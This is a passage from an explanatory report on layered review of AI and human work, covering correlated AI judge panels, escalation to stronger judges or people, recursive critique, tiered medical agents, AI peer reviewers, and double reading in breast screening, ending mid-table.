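Cho and Sun's verifier rated answers to determine when their loop should stop. AI companies also train models to give answers that raters score highly, use ratings to compare models, and block replies that a rater considers unsafe. People can't rate millions of answers, so AI judges do much of the rating. A model trained on a judge's ratings can learn to repeat the judge's mistakes.

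The standard for a correct rating depends on the task. In preference rating, a judge predicts which of two answers people would choose. The only standard is people's choices, and people often disagree. In factual rating, evidence can settle whether a statement is true, though finding it may take work. In safety rating, a judge decides whether an answer could do harm, which depends partly on rules that someone has to write. Missing a dangerous answer also tends to do more harm than rejecting a harmless one.

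### Panels of AI judges

The panel of nine judges that was worth about 2.2 independent ones shows how much correlation reduces the benefit of adding judges. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ, averaging n judges is as reliable as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones when ρ is about 0.39. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones.

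*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using public test results for 349 models in one collection and 71 in another. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to have more correlated errors, so a team that fills a panel with the best available judges may also be choosing the ones that make the most similar mistakes.

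There is little published evidence on how much a panel gains over its best member. The closest figure comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), in which 15 models answered legal questions instead of judging answers. The best model was right 90.5% of the time, and a majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time. If 15 voters were each right 75% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 98% of the time, but in this study the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

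Correlation may not explain the whole loss, because an equal vote also lets weak models outvote strong ones. The comparison also slightly favours the best model, which was chosen by its score on the same questions. Still, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and voting often failed to select the correct answer.

### Passing hard cases to a stronger judge

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a chain of AI judges that decide which of two answers is preferable. A cheap model judges first, and its verdict stands if the model's confidence score is high enough. Otherwise the pair goes to a stronger model. If even the strongest model's score is too low, the system gives no verdict.

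This only works if confidence is a good guide to accuracy, and GPT-4 was badly overconfident. On one set of chatbot answers, the average gap between its confidence and its agreement with people was 22 percentage points. Jung and colleagues reduced this to under 10 points by having the model imitate a group of human raters. They showed it five choices made by one person and asked for its own verdict, repeated this for five people, and averaged the results, so confidence fell when the imitated raters disagreed.

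The gap still fell to about 11 points when random choices replaced the real ones. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore seems to come from averaging over several different prompts, and only a small part from imitating real people.

The chain sets its thresholds using 500 pairs that people have rated. It starts with a very strict threshold and loosens it as long as a binomial test, similar to Cho and Sun's, shows that disagreement with people is within the tolerance. Testing thresholds in a fixed order avoids having to divide the error allowance among them.

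Jung and colleagues tested the chain on Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations in which users choose between two replies. These results are for a target of 80% agreement.

| | Agreement with people | Pairs rated | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 77.8% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5, then GPT-4 | 80.2% | 77.6% | 0.22 |
| Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8×7B, then GPT-3.5 | 80.3% | 68.3% | 0.13 |

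The chains agreed with people more often than GPT-4 did, but they also skipped the pairs where their confidence was lowest. A fairer comparison lets GPT-4 skip pairs too, using a confidence threshold. With a target of 85% agreement, GPT-4 rated 60.9% of the pairs and the chain rated 63.2%, so escalation barely increased the number of usable ratings. The chain met the target in 91% of trials and GPT-4 in 54%, but GPT-4's threshold had been set without the statistical test.

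The main benefit of escalation here was lower cost, which depended on the settings. With five imitated raters and the 85% target, the chain cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once per pair, and was cheaper only when GPT-4 also used five imitations. With a single imitation, it cost 0.66 times as much as GPT-4 alone and rated almost as many pairs.

The study doesn't test people alone, because its answer key is the majority choice of human raters. People find the skipped pairs harder. On average, 82% of raters sided with the majority on those pairs, compared with 90% on the pairs the chain rated. An organisation that sent each skipped pair to only one person would get some ratings that most people would reject, so it may need several people for each pair.

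### Passing hard cases to a person

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, included a test of people rating factual accuracy without AI. The study used 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini. An AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict, repeating the process 50 times per sentence. The majority verdict became its rating, and the share of runs that agreed became its confidence. Separately, 475 people recruited online rated the same sentences, giving each sentence an average of 5.5 ratings.

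The hybrid used the AI's rating when the AI's confidence was above 62%, and the majority rating from people otherwise. That sent 280 sentences, or 15%, to people.

| Accuracy | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people for low-confidence sentences | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

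A single person was right 75.1% of the time on average. People were worse than the AI overall but better where it was unsure, so the hybrid beat both. The hybrid also needed only about a seventh as many human ratings as review by people alone. Those ratings corrected a net of about 30 sentences compared with AI alone, a gain of 1.6 points (p = 0.012). Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences. They also didn't test whether a stronger AI rater could have handled the 280 sentences for the same money.

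The last row of the table depends on what people saw. In nine experiments, Jain and colleagues showed people different parts of the AI's work. When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts along with its evidence, they were right on 84% to 86% of the uncertain sentences that the AI had rated correctly, compared with 71.3% for unassisted people. But they did worse than unassisted people on the sentences the AI had got wrong. Search results with selected quotations were the only form of help that improved accuracy on the sentences the AI had got right (79.3%) without reducing it on those the AI had got wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% for unassisted people).

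Some of the two-point gain from showing evidence may have come from practice. The people who saw the evidence rated later than the unassisted group, and many could have taken part in earlier rounds. In a final round with even more practised raters, the hybrid reached 90.3% without assistance, and evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing these raters the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

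### Combining people and AI on safety tasks

Two later studies tried the same idea on other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) calibrated people's stated confidence as well as the AI's and used both to decide whose answer to accept. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, then tested a wider range of selection methods on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included spotting lies, unsafe plans by AI agents, biased answers and false statements. At least three people rated each item, and the study used their most common answer.

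Without assistance, people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet 65.3%. The table shows how their results overlapped.

| Share of all items | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

A perfect selector would take the people's answer in the top-right cell and Sonnet's in the bottom-left, and would be right 78.0% of the time. People complement a model better than a second model does. Their errors correlated with models' errors at about 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. On items held back for testing, a perfect selector would be right 78% to 79% of the time when choosing between a person's answer and a model's, but only 74.9% when choosing between the two models' answers.

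Real selectors captured almost none of this. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human–AI pairing, and the selectors averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Even this average overstates their performance, because it uses the selection rule that did best on the test items in each combination.

The confidence scores were too weak to show reliably when to use the human raters' answer instead of Sonnet's. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure for agreement among the human raters was 64%. A selector has to find the 12.7% of items where people can correct Sonnet without losing too many of the 15.5% where Sonnet is right and they are wrong.

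Jain and colleagues had several advantages over Shi and colleagues. They measured their AI rater's confidence over 50 runs rather than at most five, and they set a threshold for one task rather than fitting each selection rule to several tasks at once. The safety datasets were difficult by design, since the selection process excluded those on which a screening model scored 70% or more. The DeepMind result shows that escalation to people can work when confidence is well calibrated for the task, but it isn't enough evidence to assume the same gain elsewhere.

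The safety study also confirmed that showing people an AI's conclusions can make them less accurate where the AI is wrong. In one condition, people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a reason. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In another condition, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in most of the answers. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. People also recognised fewer of the unsafe plans, down from 89.7% to 81.2% in the first condition and 84.9% in the second.

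Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove the assistance caused the changes. Still, an organisation that measured only overall accuracy would have noticed little wrong with either design, even though the human layer had become much less able to correct the AI.

### Tiers of medical reviewers

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, proposed a system called TAO, modelled on the way hospital staff refer cases upwards. It works as follows:

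1. One AI agent decides which kinds of expertise a case needs, such as a pharmacist or an ethicist. Another places these experts, all played by AI models, in up to three tiers.
2. Agents in the lowest tier assess the case. Each gives a risk level, a confidence score, its reasoning and a recommendation on whether to escalate. Agents in the same tier can discuss the case.
3. If any agent in the tier recommends escalation, or the tier decides on it jointly, the case is put to the next tier.
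4. The next tier can accept the case or send it back with feedback. The second tier accepted 85% of the cases offered to it, and the third accepted 70%.
5. A final agent reads all the assessments and discussions and gives the answer.

TAO can also escalate cases to a human reviewer. Unlike the DeepMind hybrid, it tended to do so when its agents were confident, mostly in cases they rated as high or critical risk. This could help catch simple but dangerous errors, such as a wrong drug dose.

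Kim and colleagues compared TAO with ten other methods on five tests. MedSafetyBench contains requests that violate medical ethics. The red-teaming test uses realistic prompts meant to provoke unsafe, false or privacy-breaching replies. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about health, and Medical Triage covers decisions about who should get treatment under a given ethical principle. MM-SafetyBench uses pictures meant to trick a model into giving unsafe advice. All these results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

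| | Direct answer | Best single-agent method | Debate | TAO | TAO's lead over the runner-up | Combined spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSafetyBench (1 to 5) | 4.42 | 4.56 | 4.81 | 4.85 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Red teaming | 48.5% | 57.9% | 60.6% | 64.6% | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| SafetyBench | 90.8% | 91.3% | 86.0% | 92.0% | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Medical Triage | 53.2% | 57.1% | 55.5% | 62.0% | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 84.7% | 89.2% | 87.4% | 90.3% | 1.1 | 2.2 |

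The last column gives the combined spread for TAO and the runner-up, which is the square root of the sum of their squared ± figures. TAO's lead is larger than this spread only on Medical Triage. Two methods tied for second place there, and the lead is slightly smaller than the spread when TAO is compared with the more variable one. Medical Triage also has only 62 scenarios, so 4.9 points is about three scenarios.

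TAO's gains on red teaming and triage are more believable because it also came first on both tests with Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's o3. It led by 8.2 and 4.7 points on red teaming and by 3.4 and 1.8 on triage. On the other three tests, its lead was small or absent with every model.

Kim and colleagues describe the MedSafetyBench scores as harmfulness scores, where lower is safer, but their tables mark the highest scores as best. The tables probably use a reversed scale. If they don't, TAO was the least safe of the 11 methods.

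TAO also had a larger budget than the single agents. In a sample run with Gemini 2.0 Flash, it cost 6.3 times as much as a direct answer on average, and 21 times as much on triage. The fairest comparison is with MDAgents, an earlier system that varies the number of agents with the difficulty of the question, because it cost about the same as TAO on average. TAO beat MDAgents on all five tests. On red teaming, it scored 10.4 points higher and cost less. This suggests that how agents are organised matters, but it doesn't show that several agents are better than one with the same budget.

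Kim and colleagues also compared TAO on triage with a majority vote among the same number of agents. TAO peaked at 68.6% with six agents, while the vote levelled off at about 62.8%. TAO's score at each size was the best of several arrangements, so it had more chances to do well by luck.

### Which tiers matter

Kim and colleagues tested whether the tiers themselves helped by putting all the agents into one tier. Full TAO scored over 3.2% higher than these single-tier versions, which still had several agents. The test therefore compares escalation with a flat panel, not with single-layer review. A single agent that played all the roles in turn came close to full TAO.

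In another test, on MedSafetyBench, removing the first tier reduced safety the most and removing the third reduced it the least. Kim and colleagues conclude that the first tier is an essential filter. But the first tier had three agents, the second two and the third one, so the same pattern would appear if every agent contributed equally.

A further experiment gives better support for their conclusion. With the strongest models in the first tier and weaker ones above, TAO was nearly as safe as with the strongest models throughout. The reverse order was less safe. Jung and colleagues' design instead starts with the cheapest judge, which is workable because they tested against human ratings how far to trust that judge's confidence. TAO has no such calibration, and if a weak first tier misses a dangerous case, the stronger tiers never receive it.

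### Adding doctors to the tiers

In a study of 20 triage scenarios, six doctors first chose a treatment themselves, then commented on TAO's reasoning. TAO was right in eight cases (40%) on its own and in 12 (60%) with the doctors' feedback. The doctors alone averaged 51.8%.

The feedback repaired four answers and damaged none, which is promising but not statistically significant. If feedback were equally likely to repair or damage an answer, four changes would all go the same way 12.5% of the time. The combined system also beat only the average doctor. A majority vote of all six doctors might have done better, since voting helped the DeepMind raters by more than five points.

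The doctors agreed moderately on whether the system had been right to ask for human help (a reliability score of 0.61 out of 1). They hardly agreed on whether its recommendations were appropriate (0.26), and not at all on whether it had dealt with the main safety risks (−0.10). If experts disagree this much, sending a case to one of them may settle it without making the answer more reliable.

### Judging a critique instead of an answer

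Escalation to people becomes less useful when the task is too hard for them. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) proposes having people judge critiques instead. Two reviewers read the same two answers to a question, and each writes a critique and gives a verdict. Another reviewer then reads the answers and both critiques and gives a new verdict. The hope is that judging a critique is easier than writing one, because the critique already points to the steps that matter.

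Wen and colleagues first tested this without AI. Thirty-two graduates worked on five Chinese exams of 64 multiple-choice questions each. A critique of critiques takes about as much work as five separate answers, or as two answers and three critiques, so the table includes majority votes that take about the same amount of work.

| Accuracy | One answer | Vote of five answers | One critique | Vote of three critiques | Critique of critiques |
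|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1% | 55.8% | 58.1% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 82.5% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese | 71.6% | 79.7% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.4% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

The critique of critiques scored 12 to 24 points higher than a single answer, but voting achieved most of that gain. Compared with the better of the two votes, it gained four points in mathematics and at most 1.6 points, or one question, elsewhere. A third level of critique did somewhat better, beating the best matched vote by 3.9 points in English and 2.6 in mathematics. Most stages took no longer than answering the question directly.

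The same people then judged work by two AI models, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B, on harder questions. The models wrote the answers and the earlier critiques, and a person gave the final verdict.

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | People judging answers | People judging critiques | People judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
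| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

In every row, people who judged the AI's answers did better than either the people or the AI alone. This is encouraging because the people were much worse at the questions than the larger model. The case for adding further levels of critique is weaker. Average accuracy across the four rows was 62.1% when people judged answers, 64.5% when they judged critiques and 64.1% when they judged critiques of critiques. Judging critiques of critiques did worse than judging critiques in three of the four rows. Wen and colleagues also left out questions that a model always or never got right, so the gains may not carry over to ordinary work.

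Shi and colleagues later found that raters who also read AI-written reasons were worse at correcting the AI's mistakes. They didn't test recursive critique, but people who read two critiques by the same model may have the same trouble when both critiques make the same mistake.

AI models were poor judges of critiques in Wen and colleagues' tests. For most of the models, critiques at any level rarely improved on the original answers. When Qwen2.5-14B saw one right and one wrong answer, it gave the right one 55.5% of the time. Reviewing critiques instead didn't help, as it was right 55.7% of the time at the second level and 52.3% at the third. It gave the right answer 98.4% of the time when both answers it saw were right, but only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong.

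## Scientific papers: panels of human and AI reviewers

A reviewer of a scientific paper has to choose what to criticise, whereas a judge comparing two answers has a definite question to decide. As with bugs in real code, nobody has a complete list of a paper's flaws. Reviewers can be tested on planted errors, as in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), but this measures recall, not whether their other comments are right.

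A useful review should find the serious flaws but leave out criticisms that are wrong or trivial, because authors may spend weeks answering them. Competent reviewers also disagree. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted. If the committees had chosen papers at random at the same acceptance rates, that share would have been about three quarters. A second reviewer who disagrees with the first may therefore be wrong, or may be adding a legitimate view.

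### How 45 scientists graded the reviews

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours grading reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The human reviews were the journals' own, which were later published. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the manuscripts as first submitted. They could open the supplementary files and the authors' code, and could search the web except for the publisher's sites. Each model could make at most five criticisms per paper.

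The scientists graded 2,960 individual criticisms in three steps:

1. Is the criticism correct and clearly stated?
2. If it is correct, is it significant, marginal or not worth making?
3. If it is at least marginal, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

A *strong* criticism is correct, significant and well supported. On average, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were strong, compared with 53.1% for Claude, 50.2% for Gemini, 48.2% for each paper's best human reviewer and 36.2% for its worst. Only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). The best humans were correct more often (92%, compared with 82% to 86% for the AI reviewers), but more of the AI reviewers' correct criticisms were significant.

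These percentages favour short lists of criticisms. Kim and colleagues describe the limit of five as a stricter bar for the AI reviewers, but it also encourages them to pick their best criticisms. Human reviewers made 8.8 on average, including small requests that lower their share of strong criticisms. The AI reviewers were also told to quote evidence for each criticism. Significance is partly a matter of opinion, since two scientists grading the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time.

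### What each panel produced

Kim and colleagues simulated three-reviewer panels with different mixes of humans and AI for the 53 papers that had three human and three AI reviews. The numbers are averages per paper.

| Panel | All criticisms | Strong | Made by only one reviewer | Strong and made by only one | Weak criticisms for each one in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 humans | 25.8 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
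| 2 humans, 1 AI | 21.4 | 9.9 | 10.9 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 human, 2 AI | 17.1 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 3 AI | 12.7 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

Three AI reviewers produced 3.1 distinct issues per paper, compared with 11.5 for three human reviewers. The AI panel's shorter reviews and greater overlap between reviewers contribute about equally to this gap. The AI panel made half as many criticisms as the human panel, and 24% of them were raised by just one reviewer, compared with 45% on the human panel.

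Much of the difference in length comes from the limit of five criticisms. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.4 make up to 15, it made 7.4 on average instead of 3.6, and it matched 42% of strong human criticisms instead of 27%. An organisation that wants more coverage could therefore ask one AI reviewer for a longer list before paying for a second reviewer.

Overlap between AI reviewers is a more serious problem. Kim and colleagues compared every criticism by one reviewer with every criticism by another. The two criticisms were the same in 20.9% of pairs when both reviewers were AI, and in 3.4% when both were human. This sixfold ratio exaggerates the difference, because humans listed more criticisms (8.8 on average, compared with 4.2 for AI) and longer lists contain more pairs that can't match. Even two reviewers who agreed on everything would match in only 24% of pairs with lists of 4.2 criticisms,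 and 11% with lists of 8.8. Relative to those maximums, AI reviewers overlap about three times as much as humans. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) also found less diversity among AI reviewers than among human ones, using papers submitted to the AI conference ICLR.

Overlap between AI reviewers' criticisms limits what a larger panel can add. One AI reviewer matched 36% of the strong human criticisms and three together matched 59%, while three independent reviewers with the same average match rate would have matched 74%.

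However, 3.1 understates the number of different issues an author hears about, because it leaves out any issue that two AI reviewers both raise. If two or three reviewers raised each shared issue, once each, the AI panel raised six to eight different issues and the human panel raised 16 to 19. Counting strong criticisms the same way gives about four for the AI panel and seven for the human panel. On that estimate, three AI reviewers give an author about 60% as many useful issues as three humans do, rather than the 46% implied by the table.

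Replacing one human with an AI reviewer left the number of strong, distinct criticisms unchanged and gave authors 17% less to read. Replacing a second human lowered the number slightly, though the drop could be due to chance. One AI reviewer adds to a human panel by doing work that people tend to skip. GPT-5.2 compared the equations in a physics paper with the authors' program and found that readers couldn't tell which version of the method the authors had run. The scientist who graded the review admitted that they don't regularly read code because it takes too long.

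AI reviewers also made mistakes that a specialist would avoid. Claude criticised a study of air pollution for ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the paper had an equation correcting it. GPT-5.2 asked particle physicists to publish details that their collaboration at CERN normally keeps internal. In their written comments, the scientists complained most often about criticisms that ignored the norms of a field.

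Kim and colleagues did not test adding an AI reviewer to three human reviewers, the obvious choice for a journal that already uses three. All 82 papers were eventually published, so the study can't show which panel is best at stopping bad papers.

### What the AI filter removed

Kim and colleagues then used GPT-5.4 as a meta-reviewer to remove every criticism it did not rate as strong. Its decisions can be checked against the scientists' grades.

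| Panel | Criticisms removed | Weak ones removed | Strong ones removed | Strong share before | Strong share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 humans | 14.0 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 43% | 55% |
| 2 humans, 1 AI | 10.4 | 6.8 | 3.6 | 46% | 57% |
| 1 human, 2 AI | 6.9 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 51% | 60% |
| 3 AI | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 59% | 63% |

A third of the criticisms the filter removed from the human panel were strong, compared with nearly half of those it removed from the AI panel. It removed 64% of the human panel's weak criticisms and 42% of its strong ones, but only 33% and 21% of the AI panel's. Some of the filter's apparent selectivity therefore comes from favoring the way AI reviewers write.

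The filter's mistakes help to explain this. In 41 cases, it rejected a criticism that two scientists had both accepted, usually because the paper dealt with part of the problem. For example, one human reviewer complained that a paper didn't report sample sizes consistently, and the filter rejected the complaint because the paper usually reported them. In another 13 cases, the filter accepted a criticism that both scientists had rejected. Ten of these criticisms came from AI reviewers, which tended to use precise technical language that the filter didn't check closely enough.

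A second filter from another company might not catch these mistakes, because the three AI meta-reviewers applied a shared standard that differed from the scientists'. They agreed with each other on significance 85% to 89% of the time, but with the scientists only 54% to 65% of the time.

### From four AI reviewers to ten

*Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) measured the effect of an author adding more AI reviewers. The study used 20 computer architecture submissions from Wu's own research and the conference reviews they had received. For each paper, a program picked reviewers from a pool of 200 invented characters with different specialities and concerns. Claude Opus 4.7 played all of them, and each made five to ten comments without seeing the others'.

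| AI reviewers | 4 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of human criticisms | 72% | 77% | 85% |
| Comments per paper | 38 | – | 94 |
| False alarms per paper | 9 | – | 29 |

Conference reviewers made about 34 criticisms per paper, so a 13-point gain in recall means the larger panel caught four or five more of them. It made 56 extra comments to do so. About 20 of these matched nothing the human reviewers had written, and most of the other 36 must have repeated criticisms the smaller panel had already caught.

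A "false alarm" in this study means only that no human reviewer raised the issue, so some of the 29 may be valid. Recall may be overstated because Claude Opus 4.7 also did the matching and counted loosely related comments as matches. A list of 94 comments has more chances of a loose match than a list of 38. Wu didn't test a single reviewer or give the smaller panel an equal budget, for example by asking four reviewers for longer lists.

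Recall shows no sign of levelling off by ten reviewers, but 20 papers are too few to tell. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which combined between one and six AI reviews, the second review brought the largest gain in most conditions, and detection of contradictions was still improving at six reviews. The choice of model mattered less than Wu's preference for the strongest one suggests. Ten reviewers played by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 83% recall, which was higher than the recall of seven reviewers played by Opus.

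### Revising the review before adding to it

A review can itself go through a revision loop. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a system at the AAAI-26 conference that drafted a review in stages, checked the draft for unsupported claims and rewrote it. EquiReview-R, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, introduced, goes further by treating missing criticisms and unjustified ones as separate problems. It starts from an existing AI review and works as follows:

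1. For each unresolved criticism, it collects the strongest evidence on both sides and states what would settle the question.
2. It keeps criticisms that the evidence supports, narrows those that claim too much, and removes those that are refuted, duplicated or already answered. A serious criticism that it can't settle stays in the review.
3. It searches the paper for missing issues twice, once without seeing the revised review and once with it, to look for topics the review doesn't cover.
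4. It adds valid new issues and merges duplicates.
5. It decides whether to stop, continue with another round, or defer because the question needs missing material or a human expert.

Zhang and colleagues tested EquiReview-R on 271 AI papers that they had not used to develop it. The baseline, E3, is an AI reviewer designed to find as many issues as possible. It makes eight model calls per paper and is single-pass only in the sense that it doesn't revise its criticisms. A second version of E3 repeated its search until it had used about as much computation as EquiReview-R.

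| | E3 | E3, matched budget | EquiReview-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls per paper | 8.0 | 23.7 | 23.5 |
| Output tokens per paper | 8,900 | 24,900 | 24,700 |
| Papers with a major omission | 14.4% | 13.7% | 12.5% |
| Papers with a major unjustified criticism | 15.5% | 17.3% | 8.1% |
| Known issues covered | 95.4% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| Criticisms shown to the reader | 17.6 | 21.9 | 12.9 |

Repeating the search nearly tripled E3's computation and achieved very little. Two fewer papers had a major omission, but five more had a major unjustified criticism. EquiReview-R used the same amount of computation for revision and cut the number of papers with a major unjustified criticism from 42 to 22 (95% confidence interval for the drop, 3.1 to 11.6 percentage points). Zhang and colleagues claim only that EquiReview-R is no worse than E3 on omissions, within their chosen margin.

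They also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without revision, the share of papers with a major unjustified criticism rose from 8.1% to 14.2%, nearly E3's level. Major omissions rose from 12.5% to 17.5% without the independent search, and to 16.7% without the search that is given the review. Both figures are higher than E3's 14.4%, which suggests that revision loses some valid issues and that the system needs both searches to make up for it.

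The stopping rule ended the review on 142 papers, of which eight (5.6%) had a major omission. The rate was about 20% among the other 129, so the rule worked well for identifying unfinished reviews. The upper confidence limit for the 5.6% rate was 9.9%, just within the 10% target, and one more omission would have put it above the target. A rule based only on the length of the review missed the target, with an upper limit of 13.2%.

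All these results depend on AI judges. Two OpenAI models decided which criticisms were valid and important, and a third decided the 30% of items on which they disagreed. Such judgments can differ greatly from those of experts. In Kim and colleagues' study, scientists rated 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as strong, but an AI judge using the same criteria in a benchmark based on the study rated 89% of them as strong. If the judges also tend to dismiss partly answered criticisms, as the filter does, some of the criticisms that EquiReview-R removed may have been worth keeping. Zhang and colleagues say that experts and models from other families should check the results before anyone relies on the system.

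Even so, revision plausibly has an advantage over filtering, because a reviser can cut the wrong part of a criticism instead of having to keep or drop all of it. For example, a reviser could have shortened the request for consistent sample sizes to a list of the places where sample sizes were missing.

### What helps an author and what helps an editor

Authors checking a draft before submission can tolerate some false alarms because they know the work and can dismiss a bad comment quickly. They benefit most from new issues, but repeated comments also help somewhat by showing which issues to read about first. Wu's program merged the 94 comments on each paper into 29 groups and ranked them by severity and by how many reviewers had raised each issue. The top ten groups contained 56% of the human criticisms the panel had caught, compared with 28% for ten groups chosen at random. With this ranking,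 an author can manage comments from ten reviewers, even though the last six mostly repeat issues already raised.

Adding reviewers gives editors only limited help in judging which criticisms should affect the decision. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) compared AI reviews of 48 papers on AI safety with the human reviews and the final decisions. A multi-agent system raised 10.1 concerns per paper and found 27% of the official concerns about rejected papers. Two single-agent systems using the same model, GPT-4o, raised about five per paper and found 22% and 25%. With Claude Opus, both single-agent systems found 44%, so a better model helped far more than several agents did.

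The Opus reviewers were poor at judging how serious their concerns were. One treated 49% of its concerns as reasons to reject in papers the conference had accepted and 52% in papers it had rejected, so an editor would learn almost nothing from these warnings about which papers to accept. For the system with several agents, the share on accepted papers was only 10%, partly because it padded its reviews with minor concerns. Among its three most severe concerns per paper, the share was 28%.

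For an editor with little time, Kim and colleagues recommend one human, two AI reviewers and the filter. This panel gives the editor about two weak criticisms for each strong, distinct one, while three human reviewers give nearly four. But it provides only 2.1 strong, distinct criticisms per paper instead of 3.9, and the author loses the rest. A journal could avoid most of that loss by showing the editor the filtered list and sending the author the full one.

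## Hospitals: double-read mammograms and double-checked medicines

Breast screening programmes often find out which cancers their reviewers missed, because a missed cancer tends to grow until a woman or her doctor notices it, whereas journals rarely learn which flaws their reviewers missed. Screening programmes have long had two people review each image, and their records cover very large numbers of women, so they provide some of the best evidence on what a second review adds. The images aren't AI work, but recent trials use AI to decide how many radiologists should read each one. Hospitals also have two nurses check many medicines before a patient receives them, but the evidence for that second check is much weaker.

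### How double reading works

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists examine each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, for signs of cancer. In Sweden, according to *VAI-B*, the two work independently, and if either suspects cancer, the case is discussed to decide whether the woman should come back for more tests. English centres also send disagreements to *arbitration*. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied a trial in which 13 centres used a third reader to arbitrate and 33 used a group. Double reading with arbitration is therefore a hybrid, with parallel checks followed by escalation of disputed cases.

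*Sensitivity* is the share of cancers that screening finds, which is the same measure as recall. Doctors use "recall" to mean asking a woman to return, which is better described as a call-back. *Specificity* is the share of healthy women whom screening clears, so the false rejection rate is 100% minus the specificity. An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening round. Interval cancers are the closest thing a programme has to a list of its misses, although some were probably too small to see on the image.

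### What the second reader adds

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) followed 99,013 Dutch screening examinations in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the other's verdict, and either could call a woman back without arbitration. The first reader called back 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second reader called back another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. The second reader therefore called back 6.5 healthy women for each extra cancer found, compared with 3.8 per cancer for the first reader.

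Arbitration can change this trade-off. Cooper and colleagues published counts for 1,119,191 English women, which we can use to compare the first reader's verdicts with the final decisions.

| Per 1,000 women screened | Netherlands, first reader | Netherlands, either reader | England, first reader | England, two readers and arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called back | 29.6 | 35.8 | 52.6 | 40.9 |
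| Cancers found | 6.2 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 8.6 |
| Healthy women called back | 23.4 | 28.7 | 44.7 | 32.3 |
| Share of call-backs with cancer | 21.0% | 19.7% | 14.9% | 21.1% |

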